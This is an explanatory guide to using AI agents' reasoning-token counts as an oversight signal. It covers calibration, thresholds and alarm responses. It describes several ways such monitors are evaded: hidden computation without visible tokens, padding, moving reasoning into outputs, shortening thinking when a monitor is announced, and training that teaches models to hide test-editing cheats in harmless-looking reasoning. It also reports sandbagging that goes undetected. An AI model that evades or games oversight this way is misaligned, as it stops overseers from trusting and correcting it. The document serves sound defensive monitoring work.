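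Thinking time could help an evaluator find the shift from $0 to $4,000 with fewer runs, though the choices alone would also reveal it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Konovalov and Krajbich, who used people's longest response times to estimate where they were indifferent between two options. An evaluator could similarly do a few runs at each price, see where the agent slows down, and concentrate the remaining runs there.

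## How thinking time can be evaded, distorted or trained away

A monitor based on thinking time works only as long as thinking time means what it did when the overseer calibrated the monitor. Ordinary training can change that meaning, and so can the model itself, a developer who trains on the signal, or outsiders who supply the agent's inputs or report its thinking time.

### Training that shortens reasoning

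Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have an ongoing incentive to train models to write fewer. A common method is a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long reasoning during training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied three kinds of length pressure to three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested other kinds, including a penalty that depends on how often the model solves the problem. The last column of the table is inferred from the reward rules, not measured.

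| Length pressure | What earns the most reward | What should happen to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A correct answer before a fixed cutoff | Very long traces disappear, and short ones stay as they were |
| Target in the prompt | A correct answer close to a stated length | The count follows the target more than the problem |
| Comparison with other attempts | A correct answer shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem | Traces shrink on every kind of problem |
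| Penalty scaled to success | A short correct answer, with the heaviest penalty on problems the model usually solves | Traces shrink most on easy problems |

A hard limit on thinking length removes the long traces that a monitor would flag. A length penalty that rises with the model's success rate on each problem might instead make the token count a better guide to difficulty. If the model attempts each problem eight times, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a problem it always solves as on one it solves once.

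The shifts can be large. Nohara and colleagues compared two versions of a small Qwen3 model that had been trained on the same problems. On questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, one version averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. The other, trained with no length penalty, averaged more than 12,000 and got 19.5% right. An alarm set at 10,000 tokens would go off far more often for the second version.

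An overseer who responds to an alarm by reading the chain of thought also needs the shorter text to be informative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a certain wrong answer. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the sentence had influenced the answer. They scored these judgments on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, taking false alarms into account. Training for shorter reasoning usually lowered the score by 0.1 or less. At the tightest target, 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

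The misleading sentence's influence disappeared from the reasoning in two ways. With the tightest target, Qwen3-8B's reasoning omitted the sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, and these cases rose from 11% to 37%.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how short the reasoning was. Under the tightest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did under a hard limit, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. In a separate test, the models could adjust their answers to please the user, and they needed only a sentence to admit that the user's politics had mattered. No trained model's score on this test fell by more than 0.08, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter.

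*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more reassuring. It describes experiments on Qwen3-4B and a second small model with this reward:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × s(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The variable z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem, and s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a correct response earns 0.80 if it is of average length, 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer, and 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter. A wrong response earns 0 at any length.

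After this training, when a hint changed a model's answer, the model was more likely to say in its reasoning that the answer depended on the hint. The improvement grew as the reasoning got shorter, until Qwen3-4B was writing about 15% as much as before. Models had already disclosed hints more often in shorter responses before the training, but this explained less than half of the improvement in the most heavily penalized version.

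Compression alone therefore can't explain why the two studies differ. The kind of pressure probably matters. The post's reward compares the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, so a model can still use many tokens where it needs them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found little loss with this kind of comparison, and their large losses came from a fixed low target. The definition of candor matters too. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* had reported a fall in faithfulness, which the post disputes. The paper counted any mention of the hint, while the post counted only reasoning that relied on it. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the results considerably.

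The post did find more shortcuts. Asked to count the spelling errors in a text of 2,500 tokens, the original Qwen3-4B checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized version was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once. On two programming tasks, a heavily penalized version often left out code it was supposed to copy unchanged. It included the later code when that code needed editing, so it was skipping only the tedious part of the job. A language model that read the reasoning could not detect that anything was missing.

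This kind of distortion would appear as a drop in counts across many tasks right after an update. Overseers can defend against it by running a fixed set of tasks on every new version to measure the normal counts again. If the reasoning has become too brief to be useful, OpenAI suggests running a smaller model at higher effort, which can be about as capable and easier to monitor but uses more computation. OpenAI also found that asking the model a follow-up question and reading the resulting reasoning revealed more about the original decision, especially at low effort.

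### Thinking without writing

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers only once, so it has to write out long chains of dependent steps as text. A model that can do more steps within the network can make harder decisions without producing any thinking tokens.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. The measure is how long humans take on tasks that the model gets right half the time this way. For GPT-5.5, that was about 3 minutes, equivalent to about 1,500 reasoning tokens from o3-mini, an older model. The time had been doubling roughly once a year, and Redwood forecast that it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028.

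GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to have passed that already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary tests of longer tasks and assume Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate from the short-answer tests was 2.5 hours. The median was only 2 to 3 minutes across the 16 tests that individually gave a usable figure, but this leaves out the tests Astra found easiest.

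The raw scores are firmer evidence. Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and Astra scored 55%.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* shows how far this goes, using questions that chain several facts together. One question asks for the inventor a certain capital city's airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The table shows how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, named the right element as the description of the city became more roundabout.

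| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, with zero reasoning tokens reported every time. Astra's hidden reasoning has limits, since a person who knew the facts could answer the last version within two minutes. But an agent doesn't need many steps to decide on a simple deception. The post's author guesses that crude sandbagging takes zero to three steps.

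Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it can run some layers repeatedly before it writes a token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But depth may be the wrong measure. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested how much sequential reasoning models could do without visible tokens, and found that Astra managed about seven times as much as GPT-4 and four times as much as Sol. A later update to the post warns that Astra could sometimes guess the result from statistical patterns without doing every step.

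OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. The company now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

An agent that does hard tasks well with few or no reasoning tokens may be using hidden computation, but it may also be taking a shortcut or recalling a memorized answer. An evaluator can suppress the agent's reasoning and see which tasks it can still do. On those tasks, a low token count doesn't show that the agent was careless, nor does a normal count show that the written reasoning produced its decision. Outsiders can't inspect the inner workings of a closed model, so Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish externally verified information about how much reasoning their designs could hide and whether copies of a model could communicate in ways that people can't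 read.

### Can a model control its own count?

OpenAI tested a related ability in early 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports how well 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. None complied more than 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. They had less control when they reasoned for longer, and in one small model, reinforcement learning cut the compliance rate by more than 90%.

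That reassurance has aged quickly. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score was 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

These instructions mostly concern wording, and length is probably easier to control. The models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained with a length target learned to adjust how long they reasoned to a number in the prompt. Astra used no reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 responses when the researchers who estimated its time horizon told it to answer immediately, at low effort. Both results show that models can control the length of their reasoning when asked, but not that they would choose a length to mislead an overseer.

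OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation in which telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports. The model might have treated the notice as a request to be brief rather than tried to hide anything. Either way, an agent's knowledge that it is being monitored can change the length of the reasoning being measured. An evaluator can check for this by running the same tasks with and without the notice and seeing whether the reasoning is shorter with it. An overseer can also keep the prompt the same in calibration and in use.

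### Padding and work done elsewhere

Padding is text that lengthens a chain of thought without helping to produce the answer. Reasoning models often write it by default, but a model could also use it to make a quick shortcut look like careful work. The token count would then look ordinary even though the model settled on its answer near the beginning. An overseer can't detect this from the count alone, but one with access to the text can test for it by stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer.

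Text with no content can still help a model, because each extra token gives the network another pass to compute. The Astra researchers added strings of numbers to the prompt, counting up from 1, and again allowed no reasoning tokens. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points, so the effect depends on the task. A count of reasoning tokens would miss these numbers because they were in the prompt. An agent that reads a long document before it decides may have similar room to compute, so an overseer should compare decisions whose inputs are similar in length.

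A model can also reason where the overseer doesn't count it, such as in its visible answer, in code comments, or in notes saved to a file. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found that such reasoning can also be harder to monitor by reading. In a sandbagging test, Claude Sonnet 4 knew it was being monitored and still underperformed undetected 47% of the time when it reasoned in its output, compared with 8% when it reasoned in its separate thinking text. Models omitted statements of their intent more selectively when they reasoned in the output.

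An agent can think very little at one step because it did the work earlier, as a chess program does when it searches during its opponent's turn, or because another agent did the work. Suppose an agent uses 9,000 tokens to plan how to handle a batch of refunds, passes the cases to a second agent, and then approves each result with 100 tokens. The approvals look careless if the overseer counts only the last step. If the first agent planned to approve everything regardless of merit, the overseer would have to check the planning step to discover that.

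In these cases, a low count appears next to a long answer, a long note or a busy second agent. Overseers can guard against this by adding up everything that all the agents involved write on the way to a decision, while also keeping the separate counts. The total will be noisier than the count for a single step because it will include material unrelated to the decision.

### What happens if developers train on the signal

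A developer who finds that cheating usually takes few tokens might reward models for thinking a normal amount. Suppose an honest attempt at a task takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, while a shortcut takes 300 tokens and always gets the reward. The developer subtracts 0.0005 from the reward for each token above or below 2,000.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
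|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, 2,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, 300 tokens | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Shortcut padded to 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty makes the plain shortcut score worse than honest work, so cheating may become rarer for a while. But the padded shortcut gets a higher reward than either. If the model ever tries it, training will strengthen it, and the count will then look normal. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model wishing to deceive. Models can clearly learn to satisfy such a penalty, since the target method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested also penalizes any distance from a chosen length.

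OpenAI saw the same sequence in the text of a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to repair programs until they passed their tests. The prompt prohibited editing the tests, but the model was able to edit them and soon learned to do so. At first it stated this openly in its reasoning, and a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After a little of this training, the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it kept cheating but learned to write reasoning that looked harmless.

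Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on thinking time. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* predicts something similar for its TRACE score, that a model penalized for high scores would learn to delay its answers, but does not test this. The prediction is plausible, but delaying an answer may be harder to learn than adding words, because a model that has seen the leaked answer would have to avoid giving it every time its reasoning was cut off early.

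Weaker pressure could have some of the same effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too, even when the grader never sees the reasoning. One cause is that the answer depends on the text before it, so training that favors certain answers also favors the reasoning that tends to lead to them. Length could also change if longer reasoning tends to precede answers that the grader scores highly. Baker and colleagues also worry about using a monitor even just to find and repair faulty training tasks, because the loopholes that remain are those it can't detect. The model may learn to prefer those loopholes, though the researchers had found no evidence of this.

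Training on thinking time can make alarms rarer without making misconduct rarer, so the model falsely appears to have improved. An overseer could notice this only with a second way to detect misconduct, such as planting loopholes or having people check a random sample of decisions. Developers should therefore keep thinking time out of the reward and out of any automatic rule for choosing which version of a model to release. If a developer does train on it, the overseer should stop treating a normal amount of thinking as evidence of honesty.

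### Inputs and counts that outsiders control

Most agents read text that their overseers didn't write, including web pages, emails and files. Such text can lengthen their reasoning, for instance by asking them to think hard or by giving contradictory instructions. A supplier's contract with inconsistent terms could have this effect by accident. Someone who wanted to hide one suspicious decision could also deliberately lengthen the agent's reasoning many times, causing so many false alarms that the overseer stops investigating them.

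Inflated counts do more lasting damage if they get into the calibration data. Suppose an overseer sets the alarm at 6,000 tokens because only 5% of 1,000 past decisions ran longer. If 100 of those decisions had involved documents that pushed the count above 20,000, the same rule would put the alarm above 20,000, and the overseer would miss a real anomaly of 15,000 tokens.

When a document inflates an agent's thinking time, long traces cluster around a particular source of text instead of a kind of decision. The overseer should record what the agent read before each decision and leave suspect sources out of the calibration data. Rerunning the decision without the document, or with only a short extract, would show whether the document caused the delay. A strict token cap limits the expense, but it also cuts off legitimate reasoning on hard cases.

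A customer who can't see the reasoning also has to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens. Providers charge for these tokens, so they gain from overstating the count, and software errors can make it too high or too low. Nous Research found impossible counts, which shows that errors occur.

The research on Astra has the same weakness, because its counts of zero come from OpenAI's own records. The multi-hop post gives another reason to believe them: Astra sometimes failed the hardest questions, which it would probably have answered correctly if it had secretly been writing out its reasoning. An overseer can similarly check reported counts against response times over many requests. If the counts double and response times stay the same, the provider may have changed its counting or its hardware. A fixed set of test questions would show when the change happened, but not which count was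 right. Only access to the raw text or an independent audit could settle that, and an overseer who needs certainty may have to use an open-weight model.

### From observed to conjectural

Researchers have measured changes in several models' normal thinking length after training with several kinds of penalty, so every overseer should expect such changes. It is also well established that models can compute without visible tokens, although estimates of how long Astra can do so range from minutes to hours. Providers have reported wrong counts, but it is unclear how often they do so now.

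The evidence that a model changes how long it thinks because of a monitor is weaker. It comes from one developer's evaluation of one model, and the reason for the change is unknown. When a model moves work into its visible answer, reading its thinking has been shown to become less effective, but no one has measured how much less useful a token count becomes. Training against thinking time has less support than either of these because the direct evidence is about training against the text of the thinking, though the way rewards are calculated gives good reason to expect the same result.

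A model might deliberately pad its thinking to appear careful, and someone might design inputs that make a thinking-time monitor ineffective, but both are still conjectures. They would become more likely if such monitors were widely used, since there would then be something to gain from defeating them.

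## Setting up a monitor: baseline, threshold and response

An overseer who monitors thinking time has to know how many reasoning tokens an honest agent would use for each decision, and how large a departure from that number is worth investigating. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define what counts as one decision in a long run.
2. Log the reasoning tokens and everything else that could change their number.
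3. Predict the logarithm of the count from the kind of task and from repeated reference runs.
4. Subtract the prediction from the logarithm of the actual count to get the residual.
5. Set one alarm for too much thinking and a separate one for too little.
6. Recalibrate after every change of model, prompt or surrounding software.

### What counts as one decision

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. The agents handled each request in a series of steps, almost nine on average. In each step the model writes some text and usually calls a tool. Most steps are short:

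| Output tokens in one step | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 252 | 184 |
| Exceeded by 10% of steps | 1,671 | 939 |
| Exceeded by 1% of steps | 6,571 | 3,508 |

These figures include visible text and tool calls. Codex reports reasoning tokens separately, and they averaged only about 170 per step. Many steps involve no real choice. For example, Codex often writes about 40 tokens just to wait for an earlier command to finish.

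A better unit is all the thinking between one consequential action and the next. An action is consequential if the overseer would want to stop it if it were wrong, such as paying a refund, deleting a file or telling the user that the work is done. If an agent spends 150 tokens opening a customer's record, 40 waiting for it and 900 deciding about the refund, the count for the refund is 1,090. The overseer should log the planning at the start of a run separately, because it can affect every later decision.

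Most alarms will come from planning steps if the monitor counts reasoning tokens over too small a unit, and bad decisions will be hard to detect if the unit is too large. Codex averaged about 23,000 reasoning tokens per session, so an extra 1,000 on one decision would hardly show.

### What to log

The overseer should record reasoning tokens separately from the rest of the output, because an agent that writes a long file has a high output count even if it thought very little. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that thinking made up 46% to 68% of one model's output, depending on the task, and 29% to 41% of another's.

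The log should identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what the model sees, as well as the model version, prompt and effort setting. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks at the same effort in several harnesses, and it produced more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another.

Tool calls and their errors belong in the log too. Three of the harnesses started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and retries. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents often kept trying to install software they couldn't reach, and their output grew substantially.

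Zeng and colleagues collected their data through a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model provider. The proxy passed on each request without changing its content and recorded the messages, tool calls and token counts. An overseer could do the same without rewriting the agent.

A missing field tends to show up as two peaks in the distribution of counts for one kind of decision. For example, if half of the refunds ran at low effort and half at high effort, no single baseline will fit both.

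### Predicting the count

The prediction uses logarithms because long decisions vary by more tokens than short ones. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Repeated runs with identical instructions typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction, whether the task was cheap or expensive. The same factor would give a range of about 370 to 670 tokens for a decision that usually takes 500, and about 7,500 to 13,400 for one that usually takes 10,000. These ranges have the same width on a logarithmic scale, so one threshold can serve both.

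Judgments about a task's difficulty are a poor basis for predicting how many tokens an agent will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' token use on 500 coding tasks with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. The models' forecasts of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 or less and were consistently too low.

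Reference runs work much better. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four tasks alone, the typical error was 161%. A single cheap run of the new task cut it to 36%, three runs to 29% and ten to 25%. Smékal's method learns from other tasks how much the prompt and the effort setting change the cost, then uses the new runs to set the overall level. An overseer can do the same:

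expected log tokens = level for this kind of decision + adjustment for effort and prompt

residual = log(actual tokens) − expected log tokens

The baseline for each kind of decision is the median of the logged counts, corrected for effort and prompt, from reference runs whose outcomes people have checked. The median is safer than the average because one extremely long response can distort an average. The kinds of decision need to be fairly narrow because the amount of thinking varies widely between tasks. In the training data described in *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026), the median thinking per step ranged from 91 characters for agentic coding to 19,015 for optimizing GPU code.

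Suppose an agent uses a median of 1,300 tokens on refund decisions, and about two thirds of the decisions fall within a factor of 1.6 of that. A decision that takes 4,000 tokens has a residual of log(4,000 ÷ 1,300) = 1.12. One standard deviation is log(1.6) = 0.47, so this decision is 2.4 standard deviations above the median on the log scale.

An overseer has to calculate the standard deviation from many different honest decisions, because repeated runs of one case vary too little. If the overseer used Smékal's factor of 1.34 when thinking time on honest refunds varied by a factor of 2, an alarm meant to flag the longest 2.3% would flag about 20%.

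The prediction should use only what the overseer knew before the agent began to think. Suppose a dishonest agent makes extra tool calls to hide what it did and thinks more because of them. A baseline that included the number of tool calls would treat the extra thinking as normal.

The overseer can check the baseline for mistakes by plotting the residuals of honest decisions against each item in the log. The residuals should center on zero everywhere. If the residuals for large refunds average one standard deviation above zero, the baseline needs to include the size of the refund.

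### Two alarms

When something goes wrong, an agent can produce more text than usual or less. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that failed without raising an error. On airline tasks, failed runs had longer transcripts, and using length to detect failure gave an AUROC of 0.740. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.456. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, found that misleading hints shortened the average output of three smaller models and lengthened that of three larger ones.

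Separate alarms for high and low residuals are better than one alarm for any large residual, because the overseer may want a stricter limit on one side and will investigate the two kinds of alarm differently. The low alarm is of little use where honest decisions take only a few dozen tokens. Some models skip thinking on easy decisions, and because zero has no logarithm, the overseer should track the share of decisions with no reasoning separately.

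The limits should depend on how many false alarms the overseer can investigate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) frames the choice as picking the threshold that catches the most within a fixed false-alarm rate. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it averages over many thresholds that no one would use. If reviewers can handle 500 false alarms per 100,000 decisions, the overseer might allow 300 for long decisions and 200 for short ones. The upper limit is then the residual that 0.3% of honest decisions exceed.

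Setting this limit from past decisions is safer than calculating it from a bell curve. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examined 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fitted the lengths for 60% of the prompts, while a curve with heavier tails fitted more than 90%. With heavier tails, honest decisions produce extreme counts more often, so the monitor raises more false alarms than the bell curve predicts.

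Estimating the limit directly from past decisions takes a lot of data, because only three in 1,000 honest decisions lie beyond a 0.3% limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the standard deviation for a single prompt takes about 193 runs to measure to within 10%. An overseer with few records should combine residuals from several kinds of decision if their spreads are similar.

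The number of alarms can show that a limit is badly placed. If the upper limit should flag 0.3% of honest decisions, 10,000 of them should produce about 30 alarms. Either 500 alarms or none would suggest a faulty baseline. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 failure monitors calibrated for a 10% false-alarm rate never went off during testing. Their risk scores were too coarse. Successful runs often reached the highest score, so flagging that score would have produced too many false alarms.

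If an alarm stops the whole run, the overseer should set the false-alarm rate per run rather than per call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of agents about to leak information, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. With that threshold, 59% of harmless runs were flagged at least once.

### When to recalibrate

A changed prompt can invalidate the baseline even if the model stays the same. When Smékal shortened a full task description to a brief account of what the user wanted, token use rose by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task. For the refund agent, a 30% rise would move every residual up by 0.55 standard deviations. An alarm at two standard deviations would then flag 7.4% of honest decisions instead of 2.3%. Changing the effort setting can have a much larger effect. Kimi K3 used 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at its highest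 setting as at low effort.

Thresholds don't carry over well between models either. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score to one family of models and applied it to others. The score still usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but the probabilities it gave could be far off. In one case the average calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted to the family being tested.

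After any change, the overseer should repeat the reference runs and compare the new residuals with the old ones. If all the residuals have moved by the same amount, adjusting the level is enough. If the residuals for some kinds of decision have moved more than others, each kind needs a new baseline.

Recalibration can also hide a real problem. If a new model has learned to skip work, its reference runs will be short, and short runs will look normal against the new baseline. People therefore need to check the outcomes of the new runs before the overseer accepts them as examples of honest work. Until then, the old alarms are unreliable, and people should review more of the important decisions directly.

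### An invented example: 100 bad decisions in 100,000

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are bad. Suppose also that the residuals of honest decisions form a bell curve, and those of bad decisions form the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The AUROC is then about 0.76, which is similar to the better results for predicting errors from trace length.

An alarm at two standard deviations catches 15.9% of the bad decisions, or about 16. It also flags 2.3% of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 2,270. The share of alarms that are real is

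precision = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of decisions that are bad, c is the share of bad decisions that the alarm catches, and f is the share of honest decisions that it flags. The result is 0.7%. That is seven times the base rate of 0.1%, but a reviewer would still look at more than 140 decisions for each bad one.

A low alarm at minus two standard deviations would double the number of false alarms and catch almost none of these 100 decisions. It is worth having only if the overseer also expects bad decisions that are unusually short.

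Real detectors face the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors of agents that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it catches 80% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, regardless of length. Of the roughly 2,290 decisions that set off the length alarm, it would flag about 126, and about 13 of those, or one in ten, would be bad.

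The benefit shrinks if the second check also responds to length. Suppose it still flags 5% of all honest decisions but 40% of the unusually long ones, perhaps because it flags repeated hedging. It then leaves about 13 bad decisions among 922, or 1.4%. A plain count of hedging words would be a poor second check, since Althoubi found that it is mostly a proxy for length. To test for this, the overseer can compare the second check's false-alarm rate on long honest decisions with its rate on ordinary ones.

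An independent second check that runs only on decisions flagged by the length alarm will miss the 84 bad decisions that never set it off. If the overseer can run the check on all 100,000 decisions, it will catch 80 of the 100 bad ones and raise 4,995 false alarms. Thinking length is then more useful for deciding which of the check's alarms to examine first, starting with the 126 on decisions with unusually long thinking.

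### Compared with reading the reasoning

An overseer who can read the chain of thought has a much better source than the count. The best evidence is OpenAI's 2025 study of monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behavior. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, they changed something, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and asked whether the monitor could tell why the agent's behavior changed.
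- In process tests, they chose problems with only a few possible solutions and asked whether the monitor could tell which one the agent used.
- In outcome tests, they asked whether the monitor could predict a fact about the result, such as whether the agent had exploited a loophole.

Monitors did better in almost every setting when they could read the agent's reasoning, and they also benefited more from extra time to think. Results were poor on one test of whether an agent was trying to please the user.

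OpenAI found that models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, though this may not hold for every unusually long response. When an alarm is triggered by unusually long thinking, the reviewer has plenty of text to read, which will often explain the length. If the thinking was unusually short, there may be almost nothing to read, and the short length may be the main evidence that something is wrong.

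OpenAI didn't test a monitor that saw only the number of tokens, so its study doesn't show how much worse such a monitor would do. Monitors that read the text also make many mistakes. Yang and colleagues had a language model look for signs that other models had relied on a misleading hint. By their estimate, it wrongly flagged Qwen3-14B in 54.7% of cases, even though the model had kept its original answer.

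The count is most useful when the provider hides the reasoning, when the text is too short to be informative, or when reading everything would cost too much. If a capable monitor already reads every chain of thought, the count may be redundant. Althoubi combined six confidence signals, including length, and the combination did no better on new tests than the best signal alone. To check whether the count is redundant, an overseer can group decisions that the text monitor scored similarly. If bad decisions in a group still have unusual residuals, the count contains information that the text monitor missed.

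### What to do when an alarm goes off

The overseer should start by checking the log, which takes little effort. A broken tool, a changed setting or an unusually long document may explain the count. If nothing in the log explains it, the overseer has four possible responses, roughly in order of effort.

| Response | What it requires | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the decision | The saved inputs and a safe copy of the agent's environment | Whether the unusual count or the choice was due to chance |
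| Force early answers | The ability to write into the chain of thought | Whether the agent needed its reasoning to reach the answer |
| Read the reasoning | Access to the text | What the agent considered, if the text is faithful |
| Hold the action for a person | A reviewer and time to wait | Whether the action is acceptable |

Resampling means running the agent again from the same point without letting it carry out the action. If the 4,000-token refund decision takes about 1,300 tokens on each of five new runs, and the agent approves the refund every time, the extra length was probably chance. If all five runs take about 4,000 tokens, something about the case, such as a contradictory document, makes the reasoning long. If the agent approves the refund on some runs and refuses it on others, the choice is close and a person should probably make it.

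Some unusual counts will be due to chance. Bai and colleagues ran each of their coding tasks four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Normal reruns don't prove that the original decision was honest, since an agent may misbehave only occasionally, or could have a consistent bias that leads it to make the same bad choice every time.

Forcing the agent to answer early is most useful after an alarm for unusually long thinking, because it can reveal padding. After an alarm for unusually short thinking, the overseer might first check whether the agent did the work in an earlier step or in its visible answer.

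Reading the text works better if the overseer also asks the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", while the original reasoning is still in the model's context. In OpenAI's tests, asking repeatedly helped further. Reading only the model's reply helped less, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their answers. The overseer needs this step only when an alarm goes off.

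When an action is hard to undo, the overseer should change the order of responses, holding the action first and running the checks that take less effort during the delay. For small refunds that the company could recover later, delaying every flagged case might do more harm than letting a few bad ones through.

### Testing the monitor on planted cases

Ordinary operation won't show how many bad decisions the monitor misses. In the invented example, 84 bad decisions are among the roughly 97,700 decisions that didn't set off the alarm. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would find fewer than one bad one on average.

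The evaluator therefore has to induce bad decisions and count how many the monitor catches. For the refund agent, the evaluator could plant, for example, a leaked answer that makes checking the claim unnecessary, a reward for hiding a mistake, or a customer email with instructions to ignore company policy. Each planted case should be paired with an honest case that is as similar as possible, so that the monitor can't succeed just by recognizing the unusual setup. The evaluator also needs enough cases, because even with 100 planted cases, a monitor with a true catch rate of 16% will usually score between about 9% and 23%.

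Some kinds of planted case should play no part in choosing the features or thresholds, because good results on familiar cases can be very misleading. Abbasi and colleagues found that one detector scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance on that benchmark when trained on a different one. Detectors also became much less reliable when agents used tools that hadn't appeared in training.

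Thresholds can fail in the same way. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) set monitors' thresholds on neutral situations, then tested them where agents had incentives or were under pressure to break rules. As a monitor, GPT-6 Astra gave only correct warnings but caught just 1% of the violations. Gemini 4 Argon caught 66%, and the paper's own method caught 81%.

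Precision also depends on the share of honest test cases that resemble bad ones. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only this share moved the precision of the 0.879 detector between 3.9% and 11.7%. Tests also tend to contain far too many bad cases. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, 16% to 86% of samples were attacks or anomalies. An evaluator should measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use the precision formula with a realistic base rate.

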